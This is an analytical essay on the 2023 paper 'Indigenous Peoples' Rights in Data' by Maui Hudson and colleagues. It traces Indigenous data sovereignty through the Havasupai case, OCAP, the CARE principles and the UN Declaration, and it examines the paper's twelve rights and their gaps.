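# Indigenous Peoples' Rights in Data: the 2023 paper by Maui Hudson and colleagues

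## Indigenous data sovereignty before 2023

In May 2023 Maui Hudson, Stephanie Russo Carroll and fourteen colleagues published *Indigenous Peoples' Rights in Data*, a short article that lists twelve rights Indigenous Peoples assert over information about themselves, their lands and their cultures. It is a perspective article and involved no survey or experiment. A working group reviewed existing literature and practice, drafted descriptions of the rights, and sent them to allied networks for comment. Hudson wrote the first draft of the paper from material the whole group had developed. The list's value therefore depends on how well it captures claims that Indigenous Peoples were already making, in some cases for twenty-five years.

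Hudson comes from Whakatōhea, a Māori iwi (tribe) in New Zealand's Bay of Plenty. He is a professor at the University of Waikato, where he directs the Te Kotahi Research Institute and works on Indigenous genomics, ethics and cultural intellectual property, according to the university's page *Maui Hudson*. Outside the university, he is active in Te Mana Raraunga, the Māori data sovereignty network, and the Global Indigenous Data Alliance (GIDA), the international network that released the twelve rights. He is also a founding council member of Local Contexts, which develops digital labels that communities can use to tell users of their material who its proper custodians are.

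An earlier article about genomes shows the reasoning behind the 2023 list most clearly. In *Rights, interests and expectations*, Hudson, Garrison and colleagues (2020) opposed scientists' growing demand for unrestricted access to genomic data. They argued that the benefits and risks fall on different people, in response to the usual ethical case for open access, which is that sharing produces more research and research benefits everybody. Findings about ancestry can cast doubt on a community's account of its origins or affect its land claims, while many genomics projects have no clear way to benefit the community. Once the data are open, later users no longer need to consult the community, so it loses the chance to object to a harmful use or negotiate a share in a commercial one. Consent forms can't solve this, because neither the researcher nor the donor knows at the time of signing how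 the data will be used in the future.

Under their proposal, the community decides whether its data are public or available on request. The record of where the data came from stays with the data, and the community gets credit and a share of any benefit. Two repositories, the US government's dbGaP and the UK Biobank, already make researchers apply to a review committee, so controlled access is normal practice and the dispute is over who controls it. Their proposal did not call for closing all Indigenous data. They wrote that communities' own views range from full openness to no access at all, and they declined to advocate any one position. They conceded that unrestricted access can speed up science, but did not try to measure what science would lose under tighter control.

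### The terms

Nobody knows exactly how many Indigenous people there are. Kukutai and Taylor (2016), in *Data sovereignty for indigenous peoples*, used an estimate of 302 million in some 70 countries. Carroll, Rodriguez-Lonebear and Martinez (2019), in *Indigenous Data Governance*, gave a figure of more than 370 million in over 90 countries. Definitions differ, and more than half of the countries where Indigenous people live do not identify them separately in national statistics.

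*Indigenous data* means information in any form that is about Indigenous Peoples, comes from them or may affect them. Carroll, Rodriguez-Lonebear and Martinez include population statistics, maps of sacred lands, songs and social media activity. The definition is deliberately broad, but this means it also covers data that others have a claim to, such as government health records and a biologist's plant genomes from tribal land.

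*Data sovereignty* usually means that digital data are subject to the laws of the country where they are located. *Indigenous data sovereignty* is the claim that Indigenous Peoples have the right to control data that come from them or concern them, in any form and any country. This claim rests on their political status. As Carroll, Rodriguez-Lonebear and Martinez stress, Indigenous nations govern citizens and land, so their relationship to their data differs from that of a racial or ethnic group.

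*Indigenous data governance* is the set of rules, bodies and practices through which a people exercises that control, including over data that outside organisations hold. Writers in the field speak of "data for governance" and "governance of data". A nation needs good data to govern, and often cannot get them. The 2010 US census, for example, undercounted American Indians and Alaska Natives by 4.9%, and it recorded who identified as Native, not who was a citizen of which tribe. A nation also needs a say over the data themselves, whoever holds them. The twelve rights fall under these two headings.

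*Indigenous research sovereignty*, the larger aim in the 2023 paper's subtitle, extends self-determination to research as a whole, meaning Indigenous control of its agendas, activities and infrastructure. *Free, prior and informed consent* (FPIC) is consent that a community gives without pressure, before an activity starts, and with full knowledge of the risks and benefits. In a medical study, by contrast, only the individual participant signs the consent form. FPIC is a standard in the UN Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples, which the General Assembly adopted in 2007.

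### The Havasupai blood samples

In 1989 members of the Havasupai, a tribe in the Grand Canyon, asked John Martin, an anthropologist at Arizona State University, why diabetes was rising among them. He brought in the geneticist Therese Markow. Kabata (2024) describes what followed in *Indigenous Peoples' human genomic sovereignty*. In May 1990 the tribal council authorised a study of a possible genetic link to diabetes. The researchers took blood, found no link, and dropped the question in 1991 without telling the tribe. More samples were collected until 1994, and university researchers used them to study schizophrenia and inbreeding. Other universities received DNA for research on ancient migration. The Havasupai found out in 2003. An investigation agreed between the tribe and the university then traced 23 publications to the samples, eight of them about diabetes.

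Fifty-two donors sued in 2004, as did the tribe. In 2010 the university's governing board settled for $700,000, returned the remaining blood, and agreed to a five-year joint project on education, health and economic development. Markow denied any wrongdoing.

Accounts of the consent process conflict. Kabata reports that the researchers sought no written informed consent and spoke only of diabetes. According to *Developing Successful Collaborative Research Partnerships with AI/AN Communities*, about 400 people gave samples and all of them signed a form that allowed study of "the causes of behavioral/medical disorders". If everyone did sign, the form arguably covered the schizophrenia research. But the case for collective consent doesn't depend on which account is right, because no individual could consent on behalf of the whole people. In the tribe's view, the migration research disrupted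 its own history, and the inbreeding research demeaned all its members, including those who had given no blood. Because the parties settled, the lawsuits produced no ruling on whether a people has collective rights in its members' data.

### OCAP in Canada

The best-known early principles for Indigenous data sovereignty came from Canada. In 1994 the federal government left people living on First Nations reserves out of three major population surveys. (First Nations are the Indigenous peoples of Canada other than the Inuit and Métis.) According to the First Nations Information Governance Centre's *Our History*, the Assembly of First Nations formed a committee in 1996 to design its own health survey, and that committee came up with the principles of OCAP (ownership, control, access and possession) at a 1998 meeting.

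OCAP stands for ownership, control, access and possession. Ownership means that a community collectively owns its information, just as a person owns personal information. Control covers every stage, from collecting data to destroying them. Access means that First Nations can see data about themselves, whoever holds them, and can decide who else may see them. Possession, which the committee added last, means physical custody. The Centre explained in *Ownership, Control, Access and Possession (OCAP™)* (2014) that possession was included because First Nations generally exercise little or no control over data held by others, particularly governments.

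One of its examples is a database of health benefits. In 2001 Health Canada, the federal health department, began releasing First Nations people's pharmacy claims to a consulting firm, Brogan, which offered the data for sale to pharmaceutical companies. Health Canada had removed the information that identified individuals and considered that no privacy interest remained, but it had left in the information that identified communities. First Nations learned of the arrangement in 2007. Removing names is the standard way to protect privacy, but it did not protect the communities in this case. The Centre states in *The First Nations Principles of OCAP®* that no law or concept in Western society recognises a community's rights in its information.

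The Centre also counts the Havasupai case among the motives for OCAP, along with a similar one in British Columbia, where a researcher collected Nuu-chah-nulth blood for an arthritis study and took it with him to Utah and then Oxford. These cases can't have prompted the principles, because OCAP already existed when, by Kabata's account, the Nuu-chah-nulth learned of the reuse in 2000 and the Havasupai in 2003. But they do support older complaints that outsiders designed the research and never returned the results.

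OCAP has led First Nations communities to pass their own privacy laws, set up research review committees and sign data-sharing agreements. But its reach is limited. The Centre describes the principles as specifically First Nations, not Indigenous, and leaves each nation to interpret them. Canada's three main research funders, in their joint ethics policy, told researchers to ask their own institutions whether applying OCAP was consistent with institutional policy and to resolve any differences before starting, which gives universities considerable room to negotiate.

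### Canberra and the Māori charter

In July 2015 scholars, Indigenous representatives and government staff from Canada, Australia, New Zealand and the United States met in Canberra to work out a wider agenda. Tahu Kukutai and John Taylor edited the resulting book, *Indigenous Data Sovereignty: Toward an Agenda* (2016), the first on the subject from an Indigenous standpoint. It uses the UN Declaration as a benchmark and includes a chapter by Megan Davis, then chair of the UN's Permanent Forum on Indigenous Issues. Most of the book concerns official statistics. Maggie Walter showed that figures on Indigenous Australians overwhelmingly describe what she called the five Ds: disparity, deprivation, disadvantage, dysfunction and difference. As an alternative, Mandy Yap and Eunice Yu described how the Yawuru of Broome, in Western Australia, surveyed the town's Indigenous households themselves after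 winning native title, and began work on a measure of wellbeing in their own terms.

The contributors differed on how far sovereignty should extend. Matthew Snipp wanted Indigenous communities to decide who counts as a member, what the data about them contain, and who has access. Hudson, writing with Dickie Farrar and Lesley McLean about Whakatōhea, prioritized equal access to existing government data. They suggested that only culturally sensitive data might be sovereign to the iwi, with flexible ownership and partly shared jurisdiction for the rest. This claim to sovereignty is narrower than OCAP's.

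Kukutai and Taylor concluded that authority over the relevant information should move from nation-states back to Indigenous peoples. They argued that treaty processes have established which nations hold rights in Canada, the United States and New Zealand, but that the question needed more thought and political work in Australia. It can be even harder to settle elsewhere. Kabata describes a dispute over a genome study of San people in southern Africa. San organisations protested that the researchers had needed their collective consent, yet later research in South Africa found that San community members made their own decisions without reference to the San Council. Collective consent requires a body with the standing to give it, and the book left open how to determine which body has that standing. The editors also left legal questions for later work.

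They printed the charter of Te Mana Raraunga, which the network approved in April 2016, as an appendix. Its members regard data as a living *taonga*, or treasure, and Māori data as subject to the Treaty of Waitangi, the 1840 agreement between the British Crown and Māori chiefs. The charter's most consequential line defines Indigenous data sovereignty to mean that data are subject to the law of the nation they came from. Data are usually understood to be subject to the law of the nation where they are stored. If a New Zealand clinic keeps its Māori patients' records on a server in California, for example, American law applies under the usual rule, but under the charter the records remain subject to Māori authority. The network was concerned about this because businesses were moving their data to cloud services abroad. However, the charter is a statement by the network's members, and foreign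 courts have no duty to apply it.

### FAIR and CARE

The next push for Indigenous data sovereignty came from open science. Under the FAIR Principles, which date from 2016, scientific data should be findable, accessible, interoperable (able to work with other data and software) and reusable. These principles describe qualities of a data set and don't cover who should decide how it is used or who benefits from it. The Global Indigenous Data Alliance, in its *CARE Principles for Indigenous Data Governance*, criticizes such principles for "ignoring power differentials and historical contexts".

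The critics worked within the open-data movement. In 2017 they formed an interest group in the Research Data Alliance, an international body that promotes data sharing, and on 8 November 2018 Carroll and Hudson led a workshop in Gaborone, Botswana, to draft principles of their own. According to *The CARE Principles for Indigenous Data Governance* (Carroll, Garba and colleagues, 2020), the organisers had analysed nine existing frameworks, of which six were Indigenous, including OCAP and the Māori principles, and three were mainstream, including FAIR. Participants judged that the mainstream frameworks covered the technical side well enough, so they wrote about people and purpose, which those frameworks had left out.

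GIDA released the result in 2019 as CARE:

- **Collective benefit:** data systems should work so that Indigenous nations can use the data, for instance to make policy and evaluate services.
- **Authority to control:** Indigenous nations set the rules for their data and take an active part in decisions about data that others hold.
- **Responsibility:** whoever works with the data owes the community a respectful relationship, including investment in its own data skills.
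- **Ethics:** Indigenous Peoples themselves assess harms, benefits and future uses, by their own values.

The drafters meant CARE to complement FAIR, and used the slogan "Be FAIR and CARE". Within four years the principles had appeared in UNESCO's Recommendation on Open Science and the main Australian code of ethics for Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander research.

### From principles to rights

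An organisation can endorse CARE and change very little, and the principles give a community no remedy if it does. Hudson and colleagues acknowledged in 2023 that principles can support ethical decisions and inform law, but "they are not legally enforceable". They added that getting beyond general assertions would require defining Indigenous rights and interests in data. The Udall Center, the University of Arizona institute where Carroll is associate director, more bluntly described principles as essentially recommendations in *'12 Indigenous Peoples' Rights in Data' Defined by Global Indigenous Data Alliance* (2023).

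Calling something a right does not make it enforceable. Hudson and colleagues claimed only that identifying the rights "could provide the basis for legal recognition", either in Indigenous Peoples' own codes and resolutions or in national law. Carroll went further, telling the Udall Center that Indigenous Peoples have these rights whether or not existing laws acknowledge them. She was speaking of inherent rights, which no statute creates, but a community that takes a university to court needs rights a judge will apply. The list that GIDA released in the spring of 2023 had to serve both as a statement of inherent rights and as a basis for enforceable ones.

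## The twelve rights published in May 2023

The Collaboratory for Indigenous Data Governance, a research network that Carroll leads, ran the working group behind the list. The group of Indigenous and settler researchers collected claims and practices already in use and generalised from them, a method Hudson and colleagues call inductive. The paper does not report how many documents the group reviewed, how it chose them, who commented on the drafts, or what the comments changed. Readers therefore can't tell whether the group rejected a claim that is missing from the list or never came across it.

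The rights apply to all digital data and to anything that could be digitised, such as an unrecorded song. Carroll later qualified this breadth in *Indigenous Data Sovereignty*, a 2024 essay written with Duarte and Liboiron. They argued that Indigenous knowledge is a system of relationships with people, land and obligations, and that treating it as data makes fragments of it easier to exploit. On that view, rights in data can protect a recording of a song but not the knowledge the song belongs to.

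### Data for governance and governance of data

The list's two headings come from a chapter by the anthropologist Diane Smith in Kukutai and Taylor's *Indigenous Data Sovereignty* (2016). Smith observed that a people that has won a treaty or a land claim has the new task of governing, which requires knowing who its members are, how they are connected to the land, what resources it has, and whether anyone carried out last year's decisions. Official statistics rarely exist at the level of a clan or a nation. She expected data for governance and governance of data to strengthen each other, since better data help a people govern, and a people that governs well can look after its data.

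Hudson and colleagues place six rights under data for governance:

| Right | Claim | What a data holder would have to do |
|---|---|---|
| Self-determination | A people organises and controls data in line with its collective identity | Work under the community's guidance, and accept its changes to any of the rights |
| Reclaim | It recovers and keeps data, labels and outputs that reflect its identity and culture | Search its holdings, disclose material the community doesn't know about, and return it |
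| Possess | It has jurisdiction over how data move and how others query them | Accept the community's authority, even over data stored outside its territory |
| Use | Individuals and communities use data for their own purposes, including commercial ones | Provide timely access, log-ins, readable formats and training |
| Consent | The community assesses the risks and decides collectively | Disclose present and future risks, and treat consent as continuing |
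| Refuse | The community says no to particular uses | Stop when the community withdraws permission |

The other six come under governance of data:

| Right | Claim | What a data holder would have to do |
|---|---|---|
| Govern | The community leads or shares in writing protocols and deciding on access | Give it a part in those decisions, and make room for its own evaluations |
| Define | It decides how data represent its way of life, and who its members are | Use the community's categories, and revise them when it does |
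| Privacy | It protects the group from undue attention | Respond to requests to omit or erase information |
| Know | It can trace where data are, how others use them and who has had access | Keep a record of access and open it to the community |
| Association | Data carry a record of their origin and terms of credit | Attach that record and keep it attached through every reuse |
| Benefit | The community shares in what others gain from the data and products derived from them | Negotiate a fair division |

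The rights are grouped loosely. Possession, consent and refusal all restrict what outsiders can do, so they would fit at least as well under governance of data, but nothing in the paper depends on which group they are in.

Some of the rights, such as the right to know, would mainly require money and staff time from a data holder. With a proper record of access, the Havasupai would not have needed an investigation to find out where their blood had gone. The right to benefit is harder to apply, because someone has to show that a product derives from the community's data. Chidi Oguamanam, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, pointed out in *Indigenous Peoples, Data Sovereignty, and Self-Determination* (2020) that when researchers turn genetic material into digital sequences, they can cut its link to the community it came from, which makes a later claim on a patent difficult to prove.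 Recording the origin helps. India's government set up a database of traditional medicine in 2001 and gave patent offices access to it. By Oguamanam's account, more than 200 patent applications have failed or changed as a result.

### Consent that a community can divide or withdraw

Hudson and colleagues give the community as a whole the power to withdraw from a project, just as a person can normally leave a medical study. They also let the community consent to only part of a project. Under these terms, the Havasupai council could have agreed to the diabetes research, refused any work on migration, and reconsidered both decisions later. The parties have to settle the scope and limits of consent before the community gives it.

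The community is also entitled to full disclosure of future risks, but no researcher can disclose them all because nobody can foresee every later use. Continuing consent partly addresses this, because the researcher has to come back to the community when a new use arises. But it only works if the community still has someone who can respond to the researcher, perhaps decades later.

The right to refuse also covers the consent process, so a community may decline even to discuss a proposal. A data holder presumably could not count the community's silence as agreement.

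### Jurisdiction over data held elsewhere

Possession means physical custody under OCAP, but legal control in the 2023 list. Legal control is a broader claim because it covers data on other people's servers and even queries by researchers who never copy anything. Hudson and colleagues propose to secure this control through data governance agreements with whoever holds the data. Such an agreement would bind a university that signed it, but would not normally bind a company that had already obtained a copy from the university.

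Without an agreement, a tribe's position is weaker. *A systematic review of responsible stewardship of research and health data* (2025) notes that the bodies regulating research with tribal members in the United States, including tribal councils and review boards, have authority on tribal lands but not necessarily over research elsewhere. If a tribal citizen gives blood at a city hospital, the tribe may be unable to exercise its right to possess the data.

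### Membership, representation and privacy

Frances Morphy's chapter in Kukutai and Taylor has an example of what the right to define could change. Some Yolngu men in northern Australia have several wives, who typically live in separate, neighbouring dwellings. The census defines a household by its dwelling, so these families appear in the statistics as many households headed by women. With the right to define, the Yolngu could have the census describe their families as they understand them.

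They might not want that. Polygamy is illegal in Australia, but local welfare staff tacitly accepted that all of a man's widows should receive a pension. Morphy doubted that this arrangement would survive publicity. A more accurate description could therefore harm the people it describes, and the right to define would then conflict with the right to privacy.

Collective privacy protects a group even when no individual is identifiable. Carroll and colleagues give the example of the Pueblos of New Mexico, whose rules prohibit photographing or filming ceremonies and distributing the images. The state profits from a romantic picture of Pueblo life. They also discuss Canada's Species at Risk Act, which provides for the use of Indigenous knowledge in assessing endangered species. Once that knowledge is in a government file, a court can order its disclosure. Some communities therefore report selectively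 or set a date for destroying the data.

The short definition of the right to privacy is cautious about erasure, mentioning only "the possibility of requesting" it. Hudson and colleagues add that erasure is sometimes necessary to maintain a community's dignity. They don't say who would settle a researcher's objection, for instance that other scientists could no longer check a published result.

The right to define also covers membership and citizenship. Native nations in the United States have had to deal with "blood quantum", a colonial measure of how much Indigenous ancestry a person has, and some now write their own rules on who belongs. A hospital or census office that respected the right would use those rules in place of its own racial categories. But whoever defines membership can exclude people, who would then also lose their say over the data. Hudson and colleagues require only that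 the definition take account of different voices within the community.

### How the rights are balanced

Hudson and colleagues expect to have to balance the rights against each other, and they describe three relationships that affect the result.

The first distinction is between ownership and control. Intellectual property law applies to data differently from country to country, and it encourages people to think of data as property. Hudson and colleagues prefer to think in terms of relationships and control. Under this approach, a university could keep its title to a database while the community decided who may use it.

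Access and use form another pair. Both depend largely on whether the data are exclusive to one party or shared. Legislation, commercial confidentiality, a government's mandate or cultural rules may determine this. For example, a clinic may have a legal duty to keep its patients' records, whatever the community would prefer.

The last relationship is between individual consent and collective governance. The terms participants agreed to often limit what a community can do afterwards. For example, if people who donated their genomes consented to public release, a community board set up later has little left to decide.

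Hudson and colleagues do not rank the rights. They acknowledge that "not all rights can be met or expressed in every context" and suggest that a data user can recognise at least one of them in any context. This makes the list usable for very different kinds of data, but it also lets institutions choose which rights to recognise. An archive could credit a community by name, decline to return or erase any data, and still truthfully say that it recognises one of the rights.

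Some flexibility is unavoidable because such rights cannot apply uniformly to all data or all data holders. The UN Expert Mechanism on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples also found this in *Right of Indigenous Peoples to data* (2025), a draft study for the Human Rights Council. It distinguished data explicitly about Indigenous Peoples from data that include them as one group among others, and from data that may affect them only indirectly. The 2023 list has no such distinction, although a people's claim to recordings of its ceremonies is clearly stronger than its claim to a supermarket's sales records.

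### Who speaks for a community

Hudson and colleagues assign collective consent to the community connected to the data, but do not say which body gives it. There may be no general answer. Smith's chapter in Kukutai and Taylor describes how authority over knowledge in Aboriginal Australia is spread across several layers of society, with rules based on age and gender about who may hold or reproduce certain kinds of knowledge. An elected council might release a ritual song that only one group within the community had the authority to share. Smith also notes that many groups are too small and lack the trained people to run large data systems.

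Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that Indigenous data sovereignty relies on the assumption that Indigenous governments take a broadly democratic approach to research, or at least do not regulate it to censor their own people. The twelve rights contain no safeguard for cases where that assumption is false. A council accused of corruption could invoke the right to refuse against a researcher who wanted to study the accusation.

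The joint ethics policy of Canada's federal research funders, *TCPS 2 (2022)*, has rules for such cases. Researchers should preferably get approval from both the formal leaders and the customary authorities, such as Elders, and must tell their university's ethics board if the two disagree. They should also consider people who may have no voice in the leadership, such as women who have suffered abuse. Research that critically examines an Indigenous government can be ethical without the usual engagement of its leaders. These rules protect dissenters better than anything in the 2023 paper, but they leave the judgement to a university board, and the rights are meant to take such decisions away from universities.

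Many people also have no obvious council to speak for them. According to the same policy, most people in Canada who identify as Indigenous live outside distinct First Nations, Inuit or Métis communities. Health researchers often work with pooled records of patients from many nations. Carroll and colleagues cite a Canadian study of end-of-life care among urban Indigenous patients. Its researchers found that OCAP had practical limits and developed a different standard for a regional care provider.

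### When a member agrees and the community refuses

A community's approval of research does not oblige any member to take part. The Government of Canada states this explicitly in its policy, and none of the twelve rights contradicts it. The question is harder when a member wants to join a study that the community has refused.

The argument for letting the community prevail, which the Havasupai case raised, is that the results also concern people who gave no sample. *A workshop considering genetic research and data collection* (2026) reports that participants at a meeting on genetic research with Native people outside tribal jurisdiction took this position. They held that individual rights do not override collective harms, and that one person's participation may undermine tribal sovereignty. They also regarded the term "jurisdiction" as often rooted in colonial ideas, which is a difficulty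 for the list of twelve rights because it defines possession as jurisdictional control.

But the member may be ill and hope to benefit from the study, or may disagree with the council. Under the Canadian policy, Indigenous people are as free as any other citizen to join research they consider worthwhile. Whether researchers must engage a community depends on the study's likely effect on it. Individual consent is enough for a national survey on how the law treats Indigenous people's wills, if the results won't reflect on any particular community. A study that draws conclusions about a named community requires engagement with that community.

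This test seems more workable than a general rule favouring either side, although someone still has to judge the effect in advance. *Conducting research with Indigenous Peoples in Canada* (2024) repeats a stricter recommendation to obtain both individual and collective consent and to confirm consent throughout the project. If both are required, the community's refusal overrides an individual's consent. Hudson and colleagues identify the tension but do not choose between these approaches.

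Many researchers who reuse existing records report little about consent of either kind. *Indigenous data governance approaches applied in research using routinely collected health data* (2024) examined 85 studies, of which 79 reported ethics approval but only 28 described an approach to consent. Some of the other researchers may have obtained consent without reporting it, but a community reading their studies could not tell.

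### Data that others have already copied

The right to refuse includes withdrawing permission that a community gave earlier. Hudson and colleagues do not explain how a community can do this once others have copies of the data. The Havasupai recovered their remaining blood samples, but researchers had already published articles based on the blood. Withdrawal depends at least on the right to know, because a community cannot recall copies without knowing who has them.

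The practical remedies work only if they are in place before data become public. Carroll and colleagues report that Indigenous genomics researchers treat DNA as "on loan" to a laboratory, not as a gift. Communities can also encrypt a data set and destroy the key on an agreed date, which makes the encrypted copies unreadable but does not affect copies that someone has already decrypted. Smith doubted in 2016 that encryption could protect any modern data system. She suggested that communities might keep their most valued information in oral tradition or in their own languages, but admitted that this protection is also fragile because so few people would hold the knowledge.

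### Reach beyond the English-speaking settler states

The paper's sixteen authors list nine affiliations, six in the United States, two in Canada and one in New Zealand. The wider movement has a similar geographic spread. In December 2023, Kukutai counted data sovereignty networks in those three countries, Australia, the Pacific and Scandinavia. In 2020, Oguamanam found that Canada, Australia, New Zealand and the United States largely drove the movement and that African engagement had "yet to reach critical mass".

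One reason Oguamanam gave is that the word *Indigenous* is ambiguous in Africa. It can mean all black Africans, or only the peoples who already lived in a territory when today's larger and more powerful groups arrived. Some governments are reluctant to champion the rights of these peoples. Oguamanam did see some African involvement. Africans took an active part in drafting CARE in Botswana, and Kenya, Cameroon and Tanzania joined the early stages of the Indigenous Navigator, a set of tools with which communities monitor whether states respect their rights. His article predates the list, so it is evidence about the movement that produced the list, not a criticism of its text. But the imbalance has lasted. *CARE Directs Us Home* (2025), the Global Indigenous Data Alliance's communiqué to users of the CARE Principles, names Mexico and the Nordic states among the countries with members, but no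 country in Africa or Asia.

In many countries, the first difficulty is that Indigenous people do not appear in the data. The UN Expert Mechanism on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples notes that Cameroon's last census, in 2005, had no breakdown by ethnic group, and that many Indigenous births there take place in the forest and are hard to register. Hudson and colleagues mention gaps in the data and encourage communities to fill them, but the twelve rights do not include a right to be counted by the state. Hudson and colleagues also do not discuss a monitoring system that Indigenous Peoples in the Philippines first tried in 1994, four years before the meeting that produced OCAP. Communities in 13 countries, including Bangladesh, Kenya and Peru, now use that system.

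Hudson and colleagues say the twelve rights are not a uniform code. The specific content of each right depends on the community's expectations, and self-determination includes the right to amend any of the twelve. The Global Indigenous Data Alliance took the same position on the CARE principles in its 2025 communiqué, which gives priority to local rules wherever they exist and refers readers to separate Sámi and Asian frameworks. Carroll and colleagues likewise warned researchers against importing principles from one place to another.

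Peoples can amend the list as they like, which largely answers the charge that a few countries are imposing their model on everyone else. But an institution that holds data from forty peoples may have to follow up to forty versions of the rights. The freedom to amend the list also does little for peoples whose state does not recognise them, since they have no means of enforcing it. Carroll and colleagues say many peoples in Abiayala, an Indigenous name for the Americas, and elsewhere are in this position. They expect these peoples will have to bring human rights cases in courts that rely on international pressure.

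## How far the UN Declaration supports the rights

Hudson and colleagues argue that Indigenous Peoples have an inherent right, as collectives, to govern their people, territories, cultures and resources. They derive the twelve rights in data from this older and broader right. Kukutai and Taylor trace the inherent right to the sovereignty Indigenous nations held before European settlers arrived.

Hudson and colleagues cite thirteen articles of the UN Declaration, which in their view reaffirm rights to access and control data. They also cite treaties between Indigenous nations and states, and the Nagoya Protocol, a 2010 agreement on access to genetic resources and the sharing of benefits from them. They hope their list of rights will prepare the way for legal recognition.

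The word "reaffirm" implies that the rights already exist. If they do, the Declaration is only evidence of them, and its legal weaknesses matter less. But it is good evidence only if its articles extend to data.

### What the articles cover

The word "data" does not appear in the Declaration. Its drafters had settled much of the text by 1994, when few people were discussing Indigenous rights in digital data, so the omission doesn't mean that states considered such rights and rejected them. It does mean that all twelve depend on interpretation. Hudson and colleagues list the thirteen articles (3, 4, 5, 15, 18, 19, 20, 23, 31, 32, 33, 38 and 42) without matching them to particular rights. A comparison of the wording gives this result:

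| Right | Nearest articles on the list | Fit |
|---|---|---|
| Self-determination | 3, 4 | Close for the general right, but its extension to data is an inference |
| Reclaim | 31 | Partial: control of heritage, with no express duty to return it |
| Possess | 31 | Partial: cultural and genetic material only |
| Use | 23 | Inference: a people needs data to plan its own development |
| Consent | 19, 32 | Partial: the same standard, but for state measures and land projects |
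| Refuse | 19, 32 | Disputed: depends on whether consent includes a veto |
| Govern | 18 | Close |
| Define | 33, 15 | Close for membership, weaker for representation |
| Privacy | None | No article on the privacy of a group |
| Know | 18, 31 | Inference: nobody can control material without knowing where it is |
| Association | 31 | Inference from control of heritage and intellectual property |
| Benefit | 31 | Inference from intellectual property |

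Article 33 is the closest match to the right to define. It gives a people the right to determine its own identity or membership according to its customs and traditions, which is half of the right to define. Only Article 15 supports the other half, which concerns how data portray a way of life. It requires education and public information to reflect Indigenous cultures and histories appropriately. A misleading census table arguably breaches that requirement, but one in a company's private files does not.

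Article 18 gives Indigenous Peoples the right to participate in decisions that would affect their rights, through representatives they choose. It also protects their own decision-making institutions. The right to govern data follows if a decision about access to a database would affect a people's rights. That effect is easy to show for a collection of genomes but much harder for mobile-phone records.

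Article 31 supports more of the twelve rights than any other article. It covers control of cultural heritage and traditional knowledge, and its examples include oral traditions, medicines, seeds, and "human and genetic resources". It fairly clearly covers a recorded song or a set of blood samples, but not unemployment figures or hospital bills, which also count as Indigenous data under the usual definition. Article 31 therefore fits the narrower claim that Hudson, Farrar and McLean made for Whakatōhea in 2016, which covered only culturally sensitive data.

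The phrase "free, prior and informed consent" comes from the Declaration, which requires states to seek it before they adopt laws or administrative measures (Article 19) or approve projects affecting Indigenous lands and resources (Article 32). A genetics study at a private university falls under neither article. Both articles also require states to consult "in order to obtain" consent. Some governments read this as a duty to try to obtain consent, not as a veto, but the right to refuse depends on reading it as a veto.

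The list also leaves out some of the Declaration's more useful articles. Article 11 requires states to provide redress, which may include restitution, for cultural and intellectual property taken without consent. Article 12 deals with the return of human remains. Either would support the right to reclaim better than anything on the list. Article 37, on the recognition and enforcement of treaties, is also missing, although treaties are part of the paper's argument. These omissions suggest that the list was not compiled by going through the twelve rights one at a time.

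### Davis's chapter

Hudson and colleagues credit the thirteen articles to Megan Davis's chapter in Kukutai and Taylor. Davis writes about statistics, and she does not give that list or argue that the Declaration contains rights over data. She explains that missing data were the main barrier to the work of the UN's Permanent Forum on Indigenous Issues from the start. Participants in a 2004 UN workshop did ask who should control information, but they also asked what to measure and how.

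She proposes using data to check whether states respect the rights in the Declaration. Governments and Indigenous Peoples would collect facts, such as how much land a state has demarcated for Indigenous Peoples or how many pupils have access to bilingual education. They would also survey people's perceptions, such as whether they feel secure on their land. She wants Indigenous Peoples to do much of the collecting. Her proposal supports data for governance, but it offers less to a community that wants to stop a university from sharing a genome.

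Davis is also more cautious about the law than the paper that cites her. She describes the Declaration as non-binding "soft" law that creates no new rights in international law and no obligations in domestic legal systems, and calls it "replete with rights that are not commonly accepted as binding legal standards". She adds that Article 46 makes every other article subject to existing international and domestic law, so courts and governments must balance these rights against the rights of others.

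Two of Davis's points help the case for data rights. First, many of the articles restate norms found in other instruments. Article 3, on self-determination, repeats almost word for word a provision of the two binding human rights covenants of 1966, though states have long argued over whether "peoples" in those covenants includes Indigenous Peoples. Second, she suggests reading the whole Declaration as an account of what self-determination means in practice. Article 4 extends self-determination to self-government in internal and local affairs, and a government governs badly if it cannot see or control its own records. This reading supports rights in data better than the list of articles does, because it doesn't require any single article to be about data.

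### The Expert Mechanism's study

The UN Expert Mechanism on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples is a group of independent experts who advise the Human Rights Council. In a draft study from May 2025, it cited the same thirteen articles and described the right to access and control data as "implied" in them. It did not explain how each article leads to that right, so its agreement lends the claim authority but adds little new reasoning.

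The final text appeared in August. The Spanish version, the Expert Mechanism on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples' *Derecho de los Pueblos Indígenas a los datos* (2025), omits both the word "implied" and the list of articles. The experts write only that the Declaration affirms the right. They give no reason for the change, and they shortened many other passages, so they may only have been saving space. The draft was more accurate, since a right that no article mentions can at most be implied.

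Both versions also point to the American Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples, which the Organization of American States adopted in 2016 and which does mention data. Article XVIII gives Indigenous peoples and individuals a right of access, as appropriate, to their data, medical records and research documentation, whether a public or a private institution did the research. This supports the rights to use and to know more strongly than anything in the UN Declaration. But the article covers access and not control, the declaration applies only in the Americas, and, like the UN Declaration, it is not a treaty.

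The study ends with Advice No. 18, a set of recommendations mainly for states. The most far-reaching is that states should recognise and protect Indigenous data sovereignty through specific laws, policies and frameworks. The experts also want companies to recognise this sovereignty, Indigenous Peoples to take part in designing censuses and interpreting the results, and states to support data repositories that Indigenous Peoples run.

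Lobbying at the Expert Mechanism's July session seems to have strengthened the advice. The Implementation Project, which promotes the UN Declaration in the United States, asked for a call to repatriate data that outsiders had already taken. The final advice includes one and names museums, archives and universities among those that should return data and ensure access to them. The group also wanted firmer wording on a 2024 treaty of the World Intellectual Property Organization, under which patent applicants must disclose the origin of genetic resources and associated traditional knowledge. The draft recommended that states consider joining the treaty, and the final version recommends that they join it. The Asia Indigenous Peoples Caucus (2025) backed the study at the same session and urged states to recognise rights to data in law, which shows some support for the idea outside the English-speaking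 countries that have led the movement.

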